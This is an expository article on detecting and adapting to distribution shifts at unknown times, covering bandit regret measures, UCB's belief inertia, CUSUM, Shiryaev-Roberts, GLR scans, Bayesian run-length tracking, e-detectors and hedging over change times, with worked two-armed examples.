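# Change-point detection and adaptation when the time of a distribution shift is unknown

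## What is the problem, and how is performance measured?

Change-point detection is the problem of noticing, from data alone, that the process producing the data has changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists uses that include power networks, internet traffic, epidemics and seismology. In the pure detection problem, an observer only has to watch a stream of data and raise an alarm. Adaptation is harder because the observer also has to act. For example, a news website must keep choosing headlines while its readers' tastes may have shifted overnight, and it loses clicks when it chooses based on out-of-date beliefs. There is a large theory of how many clicks the site must lose to an unannounced change, and which algorithms keep the loss near that minimum.

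### The protocol

Most of that theory uses a model called the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a learner that has K actions, called arms, and plays for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round, the learner picks an arm, collects a reward between 0 and 1, observes some feedback, and updates its estimates. Often the reward is either 0 or 1, in which case an arm's mean reward is the probability that the reward is 1. An arm's gap, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own. The incumbent is the arm that the learner currently believes is best and mostly plays.

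In the textbook bandit problem, each arm's reward distribution stays fixed. Here, the distribution of at least one arm changes at certain rounds, called change points, and the learner can detect this only from the rewards. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal version, in which the learner knows the number of arms K and the number of rounds T, but nothing about the distributions or the changes. S is the number of changes. Some papers, including this one, instead count the stationary stretches between changes, which gives S + 1, so it is easy to misread a bound. A change point may leave the best arm the same, for example when a poor arm improves slightly.

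The feedback the learner receives matters a great deal. Under full feedback, it sees the reward every arm would have given in that round, like an investor who buys one stock each morning and sees all the closing prices in the evening. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the reward of the arm it played. The news site sees whether a visitor clicked on the headline it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Slivkins also describes cases in between. If a customer buys a song at one price, the shop can infer that the customer would have bought it at any lower price, but not whether a higher price would have worked.

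Some papers assume that an adversary, rather than a random process, chooses the rewards. An oblivious adversary fixes all the rewards before play starts, while an adaptive adversary may choose each round's rewards in response to what the learner has done so far. The difference matters because an adaptive adversary can undo a change as soon as the learner detects it. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) bases an impossibility proof on this strategy.

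### A two-armed example, and three ways to keep score

Suppose a bandit problem has two arms and T = 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 throughout. Arm 2 does so with probability 0.3 until some unannounced round, and with probability 0.7 from then on. Arm 1's expected reward per round is 0.2 higher than arm 2's before the change and 0.2 lower after it.

A learner that knew the three probabilities and the time of the change would play arm 1 until the change, then switch to arm 2, and lose nothing. A learner that never leaves arm 1 loses 0.2 in every round after the change. If the change comes after round 5,000, the first learner collects 6,000 on average and the second collects 5,000.

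The word for such a shortfall is regret, and its size depends on whom one compares the learner with. Write $\mu_t(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$ in round $t$, and $a_t$ for the arm the learner plays. Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best arm of each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_a \mu_t(a)-\mu_t(a_t)\Big).$$

Static regret compares it with the best single arm held from start to finish:

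$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mu_t(a)-\mu_t(a_t)\Big).$$

Only the position of the maximum differs, inside the sum or outside it, but the numbers can come out very far apart. For the learner that never leaves arm 1:

| Change comes after round | Arm 1 throughout | Arm 2 throughout | Switch at the change | Static regret of staying on arm 1 | Dynamic regret of staying on arm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
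| 2,000 | 5,000 | 6,200 | 6,600 | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,800 | 5,400 | 0 | 400 |

If the change comes at the halfway point, a learner that ignores it has a static regret of zero. The informed learner, which switches arms on time, beats both fixed arms by 1,000, so its static regret is negative.

Switching regret compares the learner with the best sequence of arms that switches at most S times, so it equals static regret when S = 0 and dynamic regret when S is unlimited. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit*, illustrate it with three arms and three rounds, where arm 1 gives a reward of 1 only in the first round, arm 2 only in the second and arm 3 only in the third. The best sequence earns 1 with no switches, 2 with one switch and 3 with two. In the two-armed example the best arm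 changes once, so switching regret with S = 1 equals dynamic regret. The two can differ when the rewards change more than S times. *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) makes the same distinction, treating competition with any sequence of arms as a more general problem than competition with the best arm of each round.

Chen and colleagues treat the choice of benchmark as partly a question of how ambitious the learner's goal should be. A firm setting prices in a new market for a month can compare itself with the best price for each day or with the best single price for the whole month. Qian and Wei add that the data may not determine which benchmark is right. If arm 2 improves for fifty rounds and then falls back, one observer might see a stable environment with a brief corruption, which the learner should ignore, while another might see two changes in the same rewards.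 When the goal is to keep up with a changing environment, dynamic regret is the natural measure, and there is a version of it for learners that only forecast. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a learner that sees every observation and predicts the current mean, with the squared error of each prediction as its loss.

### How much a single observation reveals

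A learner can measure the evidence for a change by comparing how likely each observation is under the new and old distributions. Suppose it plays arm 2 and wants to know whether the arm now gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 or still with probability 0.3, and a reward of 0 otherwise. A reward of 1 is 7/3 times as likely under the new distribution as under the old, and a reward of 0 is 3/7 times as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about +0.85 and −0.85, and the learner can add these scores up across observations. On average, the total falls by 0.34 per observation before the change and rises by 0.34 after it, when seven rewards in ten are ones.

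That average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new distribution from the old. For a new density $f_1$ and an old density $f_0$ the definition is

$$D(f_1\|f_0)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim f_1}\big[\log f_1(X)-\log f_0(X)\big],$$

the mean log-likelihood ratio when the data really come from $f_1$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It usually depends on the order in which one names them; the two values agree here because 0.3 and 0.7 lie equally far from a half. As Xie and colleagues explain, detection methods exploit exactly this reversal of drift, from downward before the change to upward after it.

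Ten observations of arm 2 after the change bring the total to about 3.4, or odds of roughly 30 to 1 in favour of the new distribution, and a few dozen are enough for a confident alarm. The learner raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms, which are alarms raised when nothing has changed, but lengthens the detection delay, the number of rounds between the change and the alarm.

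Small changes are disproportionately hard to detect. Had arm 2 moved from 0.5 to 0.7, half the distance, each observation of it would have provided only a quarter as much evidence, about 0.08. Observations of arm 1 provide none, because its reward probability stays at 0.5 and its divergence is therefore zero. A learner could play arm 1 for thousands of rounds without learning that arm 2 had improved. Under full feedback this does no harm, since the learner sees arm 2's rewards anyway. Under bandit feedback it must play arm 2 to see them, and each play loses 0.2 in expected reward while arm 2 is still the worse arm.

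### Why a standard learner adapts slowly

The classic bandit algorithms assume that nothing changes. The best known, UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", gives each arm an index and plays the arm with the highest. In the form that Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, analyse, the index of arm $k$ is

$$\hat{x}_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_k}},$$

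where $\hat{x}_k$ is the average of all rewards the arm has paid so far and $n_k$ is the number of times the learner has played it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as the plays accumulate. An arm with a poor average gets another try only when its bonus is large enough to make up the difference.

When the arms don't change, UCB is an excellent rule because it plays bad arms so rarely. In the two-armed example, ignoring chance fluctuations, the two indices balance after 5,000 rounds when UCB has played arm 1 about 4,730 times and arm 2 about 270 times. By then it plays arm 2 only about once in 75 rounds, and if arm 2 improves, UCB gets no evidence of the change until it next plays that arm. Cao and colleagues identify this neglect of apparently inferior arms as the reason UCB's own exploration cannot detect changes in them quickly. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies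 for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) prove, roughly, that if a learner plays some arm too seldom, there must be a period in which a change on that arm would go undetected for a long time.

Besides visiting arm 2 rarely, UCB also adapts slowly because $\hat{x}_k$ averages all past rewards, including those from before the change. This is a mild handicap in the example above, since UCB has only 270 old observations of arm 2, and a few good rewards can change its choice once it tries the arm again. The handicap is severe if the change goes the other way. Suppose arm 2 gives a reward with probability 0.7 for 5,000 rounds and then with probability 0.3, while arm 1 stays at 0.5. By the time of the change, UCB has more than 4,700 observations of arm 2 from when it was the better arm. If we again ignore chance fluctuations, UCB plays arm 2 in about 3,000 of the remaining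 5,000 rounds and loses about 600 in expected reward, even though it observes the arm's lower rewards throughout.

Garivier and Moulines saw the same asymmetry in a simulation with three arms and 10,000 rounds. The first two arms had mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.3. The third had a mean reward of 0.4, which rose to 0.9 at round 3,000 and returned to 0.4 at round 5,000. UCB reacted very fast when the third arm improved, because it had played that arm so little that the arm's index still changed easily. When the third arm got worse again, UCB took a very long time to return to the first.

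Performance can be much worse than in either of these cases. Mendelson and Tadmor, who call the lasting influence of old observations "belief inertia", construct an instance in which UCB never recovers. All arms give a reward of 0 for a long opening stretch, so UCB plays them equally often and their bonuses shrink together. Then arm 1 starts to give a reward of 1 in every round, and the other arms a small constant reward. If UCB tries one of the other arms first, the small reward raises that arm's index above the rest and keeps it there, so UCB never plays arm 1 again. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, their bound implies an expected loss of at least about 3,400 from this single change.

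More random exploration does not fix this. The ε-greedy algorithm plays the arm with the best average reward, except that with probability ε it picks an arm at random. In Mendelson and Tadmor's example, one arm always gives a reward of 1/2, while a second gives 0 until about the midpoint and 1 afterwards. The second arm's average cannot reach 1/2 until the algorithm has collected as many ones as zeros from it. With a larger ε, the algorithm collects ones faster after the change, but it has also collected more zeros before it. They show that the worst-case loss is at least T/8 for every ε.

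A learner that must cope with changes therefore needs a way to forget old data and, under bandit feedback, a way to keep checking arms that seem worse. The crudest way to forget is a restart, in which the learner discards all its past data and starts again. Deliberately playing arms that seem worse, to find out whether they have changed, is called forced exploration. Both reduce performance when nothing has changed, because a needless restart throws away good data and each needless play of arm 2 forfeits 0.2. With full feedback, the learner no longer needs forced exploration, but it still needs to forget. Gafni and colleagues point out that a learner that misses one change then compares the next against a mixture of two old distributions, which can make that change harder to detect too.

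### Three things the learner may not know

A change can be "unknown" in several ways. The learner may not know when the change will come. In the two-armed example, this is the only unknown if the learner has been told the three probabilities and that there will be exactly one change. The learner may also not know how many changes will come, in which case it cannot tell in advance how quickly to discount old data or how much forced exploration to do. Finally, it may not know what the new distribution will be. Calculating the scores of +0.85 and −0.85 required both 0.3 and 0.7. Without these values, the learner has to estimate the old and new behaviour from the same data it is using to look for the change.

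Gafni and colleagues leave the number, times and size of the changes unspecified. An algorithm that receives no advance information about any of these is called prior-free. For years, it was an open question in the bandit literature whether such an algorithm could match one that knows the number of changes. Classical detection theory, by contrast, starts with a single change between two known distributions, with only its time unknown.

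## How quickly can a change be detected from a stream of data?

Suppose an observer can watch arm 2 of the two-armed example in every round without penalty. The observer's only task is to raise an alarm once the arm's reward probability has changed from 0.3 to 0.7. The observer knows both probabilities but not when the change will happen. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection.

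Quickest change detection came out of factory quality control. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to Walter Shewhart's control charts, on which an inspector plots each measurement and raises an alarm the first time one falls outside fixed limits. Such a chart uses only the latest measurement, so it can be very slow to detect small faults. It would be useless for arm 2, where every measurement is 0 or 1. An alarm at the first 1 would come after about three rounds even if nothing had changed, so the observer has to add up evidence over many rounds.

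### The CUSUM procedure

The log-likelihood ratios from the earlier example are the natural quantities to add up. Each reward contributes ±0.847, and the total falls by 0.339 per round on average before the change and rises by the same amount after it. But a plain running total reacts far too slowly. If the change comes after round 5,000, the total is near −1,700 by then and needs about another 5,000 rounds to climb back to zero.

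In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed measuring the total from its lowest point so far. This is the same as resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. With $\ell_t$ for the log-likelihood ratio of the reward in round $t$, Page's statistic is

$$W_t=\max\big(0,\;W_{t-1}+\ell_t\big),\qquad W_0=0,$$

and the observer raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a chosen threshold. The procedure is called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". If the rewards are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the statistic stays at 0 for two rounds, rises to 0.85, falls back to 0, and then climbs to 0.85, 1.69 and 2.54. The observer never has to store past rewards, because the current value of $W_t$ is enough to calculate the next one.

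There is another way to write the same number:

$$W_t=\max_{0\le k\le t}\;\sum_{i=k+1}^{t}\ell_i .$$

For each candidate time $k$, the sum measures the evidence that the change came right after round $k$, and CUSUM keeps the largest sum. Xie and colleagues explain that this amounts to estimating the unknown change time by maximum likelihood and then testing as if the estimate were correct.

### False alarms against delay

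Even if nothing ever changes, CUSUM will eventually raise an alarm, because a long enough run of lucky rewards is bound to come. The usual measure of this risk is the mean time to false alarm, the average number of rounds until an alarm when there is no change. If the observer needs this mean to be at least γ, a threshold of log γ is high enough. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains Gary Lorden's argument for this.

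CUSUM behaves as if the observer started a separate test in every round and raised an alarm as soon as any test succeeded. Each test adds up log-likelihood ratios from its starting round onward, without resetting, and succeeds if the total ever reaches log γ. When nothing has changed, the accumulated likelihood ratio averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches γ is at most 1/γ. Each false alarm requires its own successful test, and at most one test in γ succeeds, so false alarms come at least γ rounds apart on average.

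The delay follows from the same picture. One of the tests starts exactly at the change, and from then on its total rises on average by the KL divergence in each round. It reaches log γ after about

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{D(f_1\|f_0)}$$

rounds, and CUSUM raises its alarm no later than that test does.

Suppose an observer sees arm 2 in every round and wants false alarms at least 10,000 rounds apart on average. The threshold is then log 10,000 = 9.21. The drift after the change is 0.339 per round, so the observer can detect arm 2's improvement in about 9.21 / 0.339 ≈ 27 rounds, which is less than 0.3% of the two-armed bandit's 10,000 rounds.

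The formula is an approximation that becomes exact, in relative terms, as γ grows. For arm 2 one can check it, because every step of the statistic has the same size. Ten more ones than zeros bring $W_t$ from zero to 8.47, and eleven bring it to 9.32, so the alarm comes when the ones lead the zeros by eleven, counting from the last time the statistic stood at zero. Standard formulas for random walks give both averages exactly:

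| Lead of ones over zeros that raises the alarm | Value of $W_t$ at the alarm | Mean rounds to a false alarm | Mean delay if the change comes at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.24 | 286 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 6.78 | 3,820 | 18.1 |
| 11 | 9.32 | 48,800 | 25.6 |
| 14 | 11.86 | 620,000 | 33.1 |

The true delay is 25.6 rounds, close to the estimate of 27. The mean time to false alarm is almost five times what the observer asked for, mainly because tests that start in neighbouring rounds tend to raise false alarms together, on the same chance run of data. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm, each step down the table makes false alarms about thirteen times rarer but adds only 7.5 rounds to the delay.

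For the smaller change from 0.5 to 0.7, which has a divergence of 0.082, the formula gives about 112 rounds. Xie and colleagues plot an even smaller change, too small to see by eye, in which the mean of normally distributed data with variance 1 goes from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations. In their run, CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations after it happened, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was lucky, since standard approximations for a threshold of 2 give an average delay of about 250 observations and about one false alarm per 1,000 observations.

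### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

No procedure minimizes the detection delay for all change times at once, so theorists study the worst-case delay, which has two well-known definitions. Let τ be the round of the alarm and ν the last round before the change.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, introduced the stricter definition. It takes the worst change time and also the worst possible history of observations before the change:

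$$\sup_{\nu}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\tau-\nu)^+\mid X_1,\dots,X_\nu\big].$$

Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, kept the worst change time but averaged over the histories in which no alarm has yet been raised:

$$\sup_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[\tau-\nu\mid \tau>\nu\big].$$

For CUSUM, the two criteria give the same delay. The statistic never falls below zero, so detection is slowest when the data before the change leave it at zero, which is also its starting value. Veeravalli and Banerjee use this fact to simplify simulations, since they only have to simulate a change in the first round. In the example, both criteria give 25.6 rounds. If the change comes late, the statistic is usually a little above zero when it happens, and the average delay is closer to 24 rounds.

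Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal under the stricter criterion, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the best achievable one tends to 1 as γ grows. So when γ is large, no procedure can have a worst-case delay much below log γ divided by the KL divergence. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, Tze Leung Lai later extended this lower bound to dependent observations, provided the evidence after the change accumulates at a steady enough rate.

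Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that Lorden's asymptotic result from fifteen years earlier holds exactly. For every γ, CUSUM with its threshold set to give a mean time to false alarm of exactly γ has the smallest worst-case delay, in Lorden's sense, of any procedure whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ. For arm 2, this means that no procedure with a mean time to false alarm of 48,800 rounds or more can have a worst-case delay below 25.6.

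That is a strong theorem about a criterion that some specialists dislike. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, call Lorden's criterion overly pessimistic, because it assumes the worst twice over, and they recommend Pollak's for practical use. The trouble is that Pollak's problem is harder. Pollak found a rule whose worst-case delay exceeds the best possible by an amount that shrinks to zero as γ grows, but Polunchenko and colleagues still listed the exact solution as unknown in 2013. Pollak's rule modifies the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios of all candidate change times where CUSUM keeps only the largest:

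$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\,e^{\ell_t},\qquad R_0=0.$$

In a numerical comparison that Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite, CUSUM had the shorter delay when the change came early, and Shiryaev-Roberts did when it came late. The difference is small, since both delays are about log γ divided by the KL divergence and differ by at most a constant.

### If the observer can guess how often changes come

Albert Shiryaev had solved a different version of the problem in the early 1960s. He treated the change time as random, with a fixed probability ρ that the change occurs in any given round if it has not already occurred. The goal is then to minimize the average delay while keeping the probability of a false alarm below some α.

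The best rule is to calculate the probability $p_t$ that the change has already happened and to raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Each update has two steps. The observer first allows for a change in the new round, which raises the probability to $\tilde p=p_t+(1-p_t)\rho$. After seeing the reward, the observer multiplies the odds $\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)$ by its likelihood ratio, which for arm 2 is 7/3 or 3/7. As α shrinks, the average delay approaches

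$$\frac{|\log\alpha|}{D(f_1\|f_0)+|\log(1-\rho)|}.$$

The second term in the denominator reflects what the observer can infer from elapsed time alone. Veeravalli and Banerjee point out that if changes are frequent and the data nearly uninformative, a rule that ignores the data and waits a fixed time does about as well as one that uses them. In their simulations, with ρ = 0.01 and a normal mean that moves from 0 to 1, cutting the false-alarm probability from 12% to about 1 in 180,000 raised the average delay from 6.9 to 27.6 observations.

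The formula underestimates the detection delay when changes are rare. Suppose the observer expects a change about once in 5,000 rounds and wants to be 99% sure that one has occurred. The odds of a change start near 1 to 5,000 and must reach 99 to 1, so their natural logarithm must rise by 8.5 + 4.6 = 13.1. For arm 2 this takes somewhat less than 39 rounds, but the formula gives 14 because it leaves out the 8.5 as a negligible constant.

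As ρ approaches zero, Shiryaev's rule becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. An observer who doesn't know how often changes occur can therefore still use a procedure closely related to the Bayesian solution.

### When the distributions are unknown

All these procedures need both distributions to calculate a score. An observer often knows the old one well, from long experience, but not the new one. The usual solution is the generalized likelihood ratio (GLR). For each candidate change time, the observer picks the new distribution that best fits the later data, and raises an alarm if the largest resulting score reaches a threshold $h$.

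The extra freedom makes false alarms easier, since chance patterns now have many more ways to look like a change. Lorden bounded the damage for the common families of distributions known as exponential families, which include the 0-or-1 rewards of arm 2. A single test succeeds when nothing has changed with probability at most

$$e^{-h}\left(1+\frac{h}{I_{\min}}\right),$$

where $I_{\min}$ is the KL divergence of the smallest change the observer wants to detect. Since $h$ grows more slowly than $e^{h}$, a threshold only slightly above log γ is enough when γ is large. The delay then has the same leading term as before, for every possible new distribution at once.

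The extra delay is noticeable at realistic values. Suppose the observer knows that arm 2 starts at 0.3 and wants to detect any rise to 0.5 or more, and falls of the same size in log-odds. For a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 rounds, Lorden's bound gives a threshold of about 14.8 instead of 9.21, and the estimated delay for a change to 0.7 grows from 27 rounds to about 44. Bartroff and Tartakovsky say the bound is usually overly pessimistic, so the true extra delay should be smaller.

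The methods also differ in how much computation they need. CUSUM stores one number, whereas the GLR scan reconsiders every candidate change time in every round, so its memory and computing time grow with the length of the stream. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes the common remedy, which is to scan only a recent window of data. The best window length depends on the size of the change, which the observer doesn't know. In the 2000s, Lorden and Pollak proposed a method that needs less computation, a CUSUM whose score in each round uses an estimate of the new distribution from earlier rounds.

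If the old distribution is unknown too, the observer has to estimate it from the same stream. In the 0-or-1 case, write $\mathrm{kl}(p,q)$ for the KL divergence between reward probabilities $p$ and $q$. The GLR statistic after $n$ rounds is

$$G_n=\max_{1\le s<n}\Big[s\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:s},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-s)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{s+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})\Big],$$

where $\hat\mu_{i:j}$ is the average reward in rounds $i$ to $j$. For every split point $s$, the observer compares two explanations of the data, one with separate averages before and after the split and one with a single average throughout. A large value means that a single average fits badly.

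Now the timing of the change matters a great deal. Suppose the averages come out at exactly 0.3 before the change and 0.7 after it, and keep the threshold at 9.21, although a real scan would need a higher one. The number of rounds the observer needs after the change is then as follows:

| Rounds before the change | Rounds needed after it |
|---|---|
| 20 | never enough |
| 50 | 64 |
| 200 | 32 |
| 5,000 | 28 |

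With 5,000 old observations, the observer knows the old average so well that the delay is almost the same as for CUSUM. With only 20, no amount of waiting helps, because as new observations accumulate, the overall average approaches 0.7 and the statistic approaches 20 times kl(0.3, 0.7), which is 6.8. The shorter of the two stretches limits the evidence, since 20 rewards with an average of 0.3 are not very surprising for an arm whose average reward is 0.7 throughout. An observer who doesn't know the old distribution therefore needs a period without changes to learn it, and an observer who has missed an earlier change may learn a mixture of two distributions instead.

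The usual formulation of the problem also treats the old and new distributions differently. Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, notes that most research fixes the false-alarm rate at one given old distribution and minimises the delay over all possible new ones. Mei instead fixes the delay at one given new distribution and seeks the lowest false-alarm rate. This suits an observer who knows more about what a fault looks like than about normal operation.

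### Keeping track of the run length

The procedures so far end with an alarm, but an observer who expects many changes may prefer a running estimate of how much of the recent past is still relevant. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) provides one by tracking the run length, the number of observations since the last change. In each round the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, so each earlier value has only two possible successors.

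The observer keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them after each observation $x_t$:

$$P(r_t,x_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(r_t\mid r_{t-1})\;P(x_t\mid r_{t-1},x^{(r)})\;P(r_{t-1},x_{1:t-1}).$$

The first factor is the assumed probability that the run continues or ends. The second is the probability of the new observation given the previous run length, using only the data $x^{(r)}$ from the current run. The last is the weight of that run length before the new observation.

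For 0-or-1 rewards, a simple choice is to predict a 1 with probability (ones + 1)/(run length + 2). Suppose the last ten rewards of arm 2 include seven ones, after 5,000 rounds in which 30% were ones. The predicted probability that the next reward is a 1 is 0.67 if the run is ten rounds long and 0.30 if nothing has ever changed. Each further 1 therefore more than doubles the odds in favour of the short run. The observer does not need to know the old or new reward probability in advance.

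The observer does need the first factor, the chance of a change in each round. Adams and MacKay call it the hazard function, and in the simplest case it is a constant 1/λ, where λ is the average number of rounds between changes. *BLAST* (2025), which applies the method to streams of images, advises choosing the hazard from knowledge of the system and using the constant when no such knowledge is available. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) treats λ as a sensitivity setting, where smaller values make detection more sensitive.

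The setting of λ directly affects the delay. The data must supply about log λ of evidence before a change at a particular round becomes as probable as no change. If the observer knew the two distributions of arm 2, this would take about 25 rounds with λ = 5,000 and 14 rounds with λ = 100. But an observer who assumes λ = 100 when changes come every 5,000 rounds will see changes that aren't there. The method therefore works without knowledge of the distributions but still requires knowing how often they change, which a prior-free algorithm is not given. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) describes related work by Lai that also computes the probabilities of several change points recursively when the distributions on both sides are unknown.

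### Guarantees without a model of the data

With the methods so far, the observer must know the family of distributions, such as 0-or-1 rewards or normal data. If the family is wrong, the guaranteed mean time to false alarm may not hold. Shin and colleagues remove this requirement with a tool they call an e-detector.

The idea is easiest to follow as a gambling game. In every round a new gambler arrives with one pound and starts betting that arm 2's mean reward has risen above 0.3. After a reward $x$, each gambler's wealth is multiplied by

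$$1+\tfrac{40}{21}(x-0.3).$$

A reward of 1 multiplies a gambler's wealth by 7/3 and a reward of 0 multiplies it by 3/7, the same likelihood ratios as before, but the bet is now defined for any reward between 0 and 1. As long as the mean reward is 0.3 or less, the multiplier is at most 1 on average, whatever the distribution, so no gambler can expect to make money. After $t$ rounds the gamblers have brought $t$ pounds in total, so their expected combined wealth is at most $t$ pounds.

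An e-detector is any nonnegative statistic $M$ that satisfies $\mathbb{E}[M_\tau]\le\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ for every possible pre-change distribution and every stopping rule τ. If the observer raises an alarm when $M$ reaches γ, the expected time to a false alarm is at least γ, because $M$ is at least γ at the alarm and its expected value then is at most the expected time of the alarm.

For arm 2, the greater generality does not lengthen the delay. If the mean reward rises to 0.7, the logarithm of a gambler's wealth grows by at least 0.339 per round on average, because rewards strictly between 0 and 1 only make it grow faster. The delay is therefore still about 27 rounds or less. The observer must still choose the size of the bet, and 40/21 is right for a rise to 0.7. When the size of the rise is unknown, Shin and colleagues average several e-detectors with different bets, since the average is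 also an e-detector. With ten different bets, the combined wealth is at least a tenth of what the best bet alone would give. Its logarithm is therefore lower by at most log 10 = 2.3, which adds at most about seven rounds to the delay.

They test the method on the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. They assume only that no game ends with a difference above 80 points, and look for a rise in the average from −1 or below to above 1. With the threshold set for a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the alarm comes during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team in 2014. This is only one series, and there was already a known explanation for the change, but a convincing parametric model of the data would have been hard to find.

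According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first procedures with any proven control of false alarms for many problems of this kind. They originally required the observer to specify the possible distributions before and after the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026) remove this requirement in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. Their method raises an alarm only when the data contradict every distribution that might have held throughout, so the distributions before and after the change can both be unknown. Under suitable assumptions, the delay is still optimal to first order. This gives the idea behind the two-sided GLR scan a false-alarm guarantee that doesn't depend on a parametric model. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives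 exact conditions under which a change in independent data can be detected at all.

A rule can also have a long mean time to false alarm and still be useless. For example, a rule that raises an alarm in the first round with probability one half, and otherwise waits for 20,000 rounds, has a mean time to false alarm of about 10,000 rounds. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that e-detectors can't behave like this, because with threshold γ the probability of a false alarm by round $t$ is at most $t/\gamma$. A similar bound holds when the observer decides during the monitoring how long to continue. Conversely, every alarm rule that satisfies this stronger bound comes from some e-detector.

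The distinction matters to a learner with a fixed horizon, such as a bandit algorithm with a built-in detector. With γ = 10,000 and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the bound $t/\gamma$ reaches 1 and so guarantees nothing. For arm 2, the CUSUM that waits for a lead of eleven ones would raise a false alarm within that horizon almost one time in five. To guarantee a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, the observer needs γ = 200,000, which raises the threshold to 12.2 and the delay to about 36 rounds.

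## What does an unknown change time cost a learner that sees every outcome?

A learner that only has to forecast can hedge over the possible change times instead of raising an alarm. It gives some weight to every round at which the change might have happened and shifts the weight as data arrive. For one common measure of loss, the extra loss from hedging can be derived in one line of algebra.

### Hedging over every possible change time

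Suppose a forecaster states, before each round, the probability that arm 2's next reward will be 1. Its log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the reward that came. A forecast of 0.7 loses 0.36 if the reward is 1 and 1.20 if the reward is 0. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) explain in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* that the total log loss is also, up to rounding, the length of the file that a compression program using the same forecasts would produce.

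Now imagine T candidate forecasters. Candidate $k$ says 0.3 up to and including round $k$ and 0.7 from then on, so candidate T never switches. Let $P_k(x)$ be the product of the probabilities that candidate $k$ gave to the rewards $x_1,\dots,x_T$. The hedging forecaster starts with a weight of 1/T on every candidate. After each round it multiplies each weight by the probability that the candidate gave to the reward, and its next forecast is the weighted average of the candidates' forecasts. The probability it gives to the whole sequence is then

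$$Q(x)=\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}P_j(x)\;\ge\;\frac1T\,P_k(x)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log Q(x)\;\le\;-\log P_k(x)+\log T .$$

The left side is the hedging forecaster's total loss. If $k$ is the true change time, the first term on the right is the loss of a forecaster who knew it. Not knowing the time therefore adds at most log T to the loss, which is 9.21 for 10,000 rounds. A forecaster who kept predicting 0.3 after a change at the halfway point would lose about 1,700 more than one who knew the change time. The inequality holds for every sequence of rewards, whether or not they are random.

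The number 9.21 is also the CUSUM threshold for false alarms 10,000 rounds apart. With this threshold, CUSUM detects arm 2's improvement after about 27 rounds. Each round of predicting 0.3 when the true probability is 0.7 adds 0.339 to the expected log loss, for a total of about 9.2. For the smaller change from 0.5 to 0.7, the delay is about 112 rounds and each round adds 0.082, so the total is again about 9.2. Smaller changes take longer to detect but add less loss per round, and under log loss the two effects cancel.

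### Fixed Share

The same argument works with several changes, but the list of candidates becomes extremely long. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways to place five changes in 10,000 rounds. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, gave an algorithm that hedges over all of them while storing one weight per forecaster. Willems and others had already studied the problem for log loss, according to *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024). Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm also works for many other losses.

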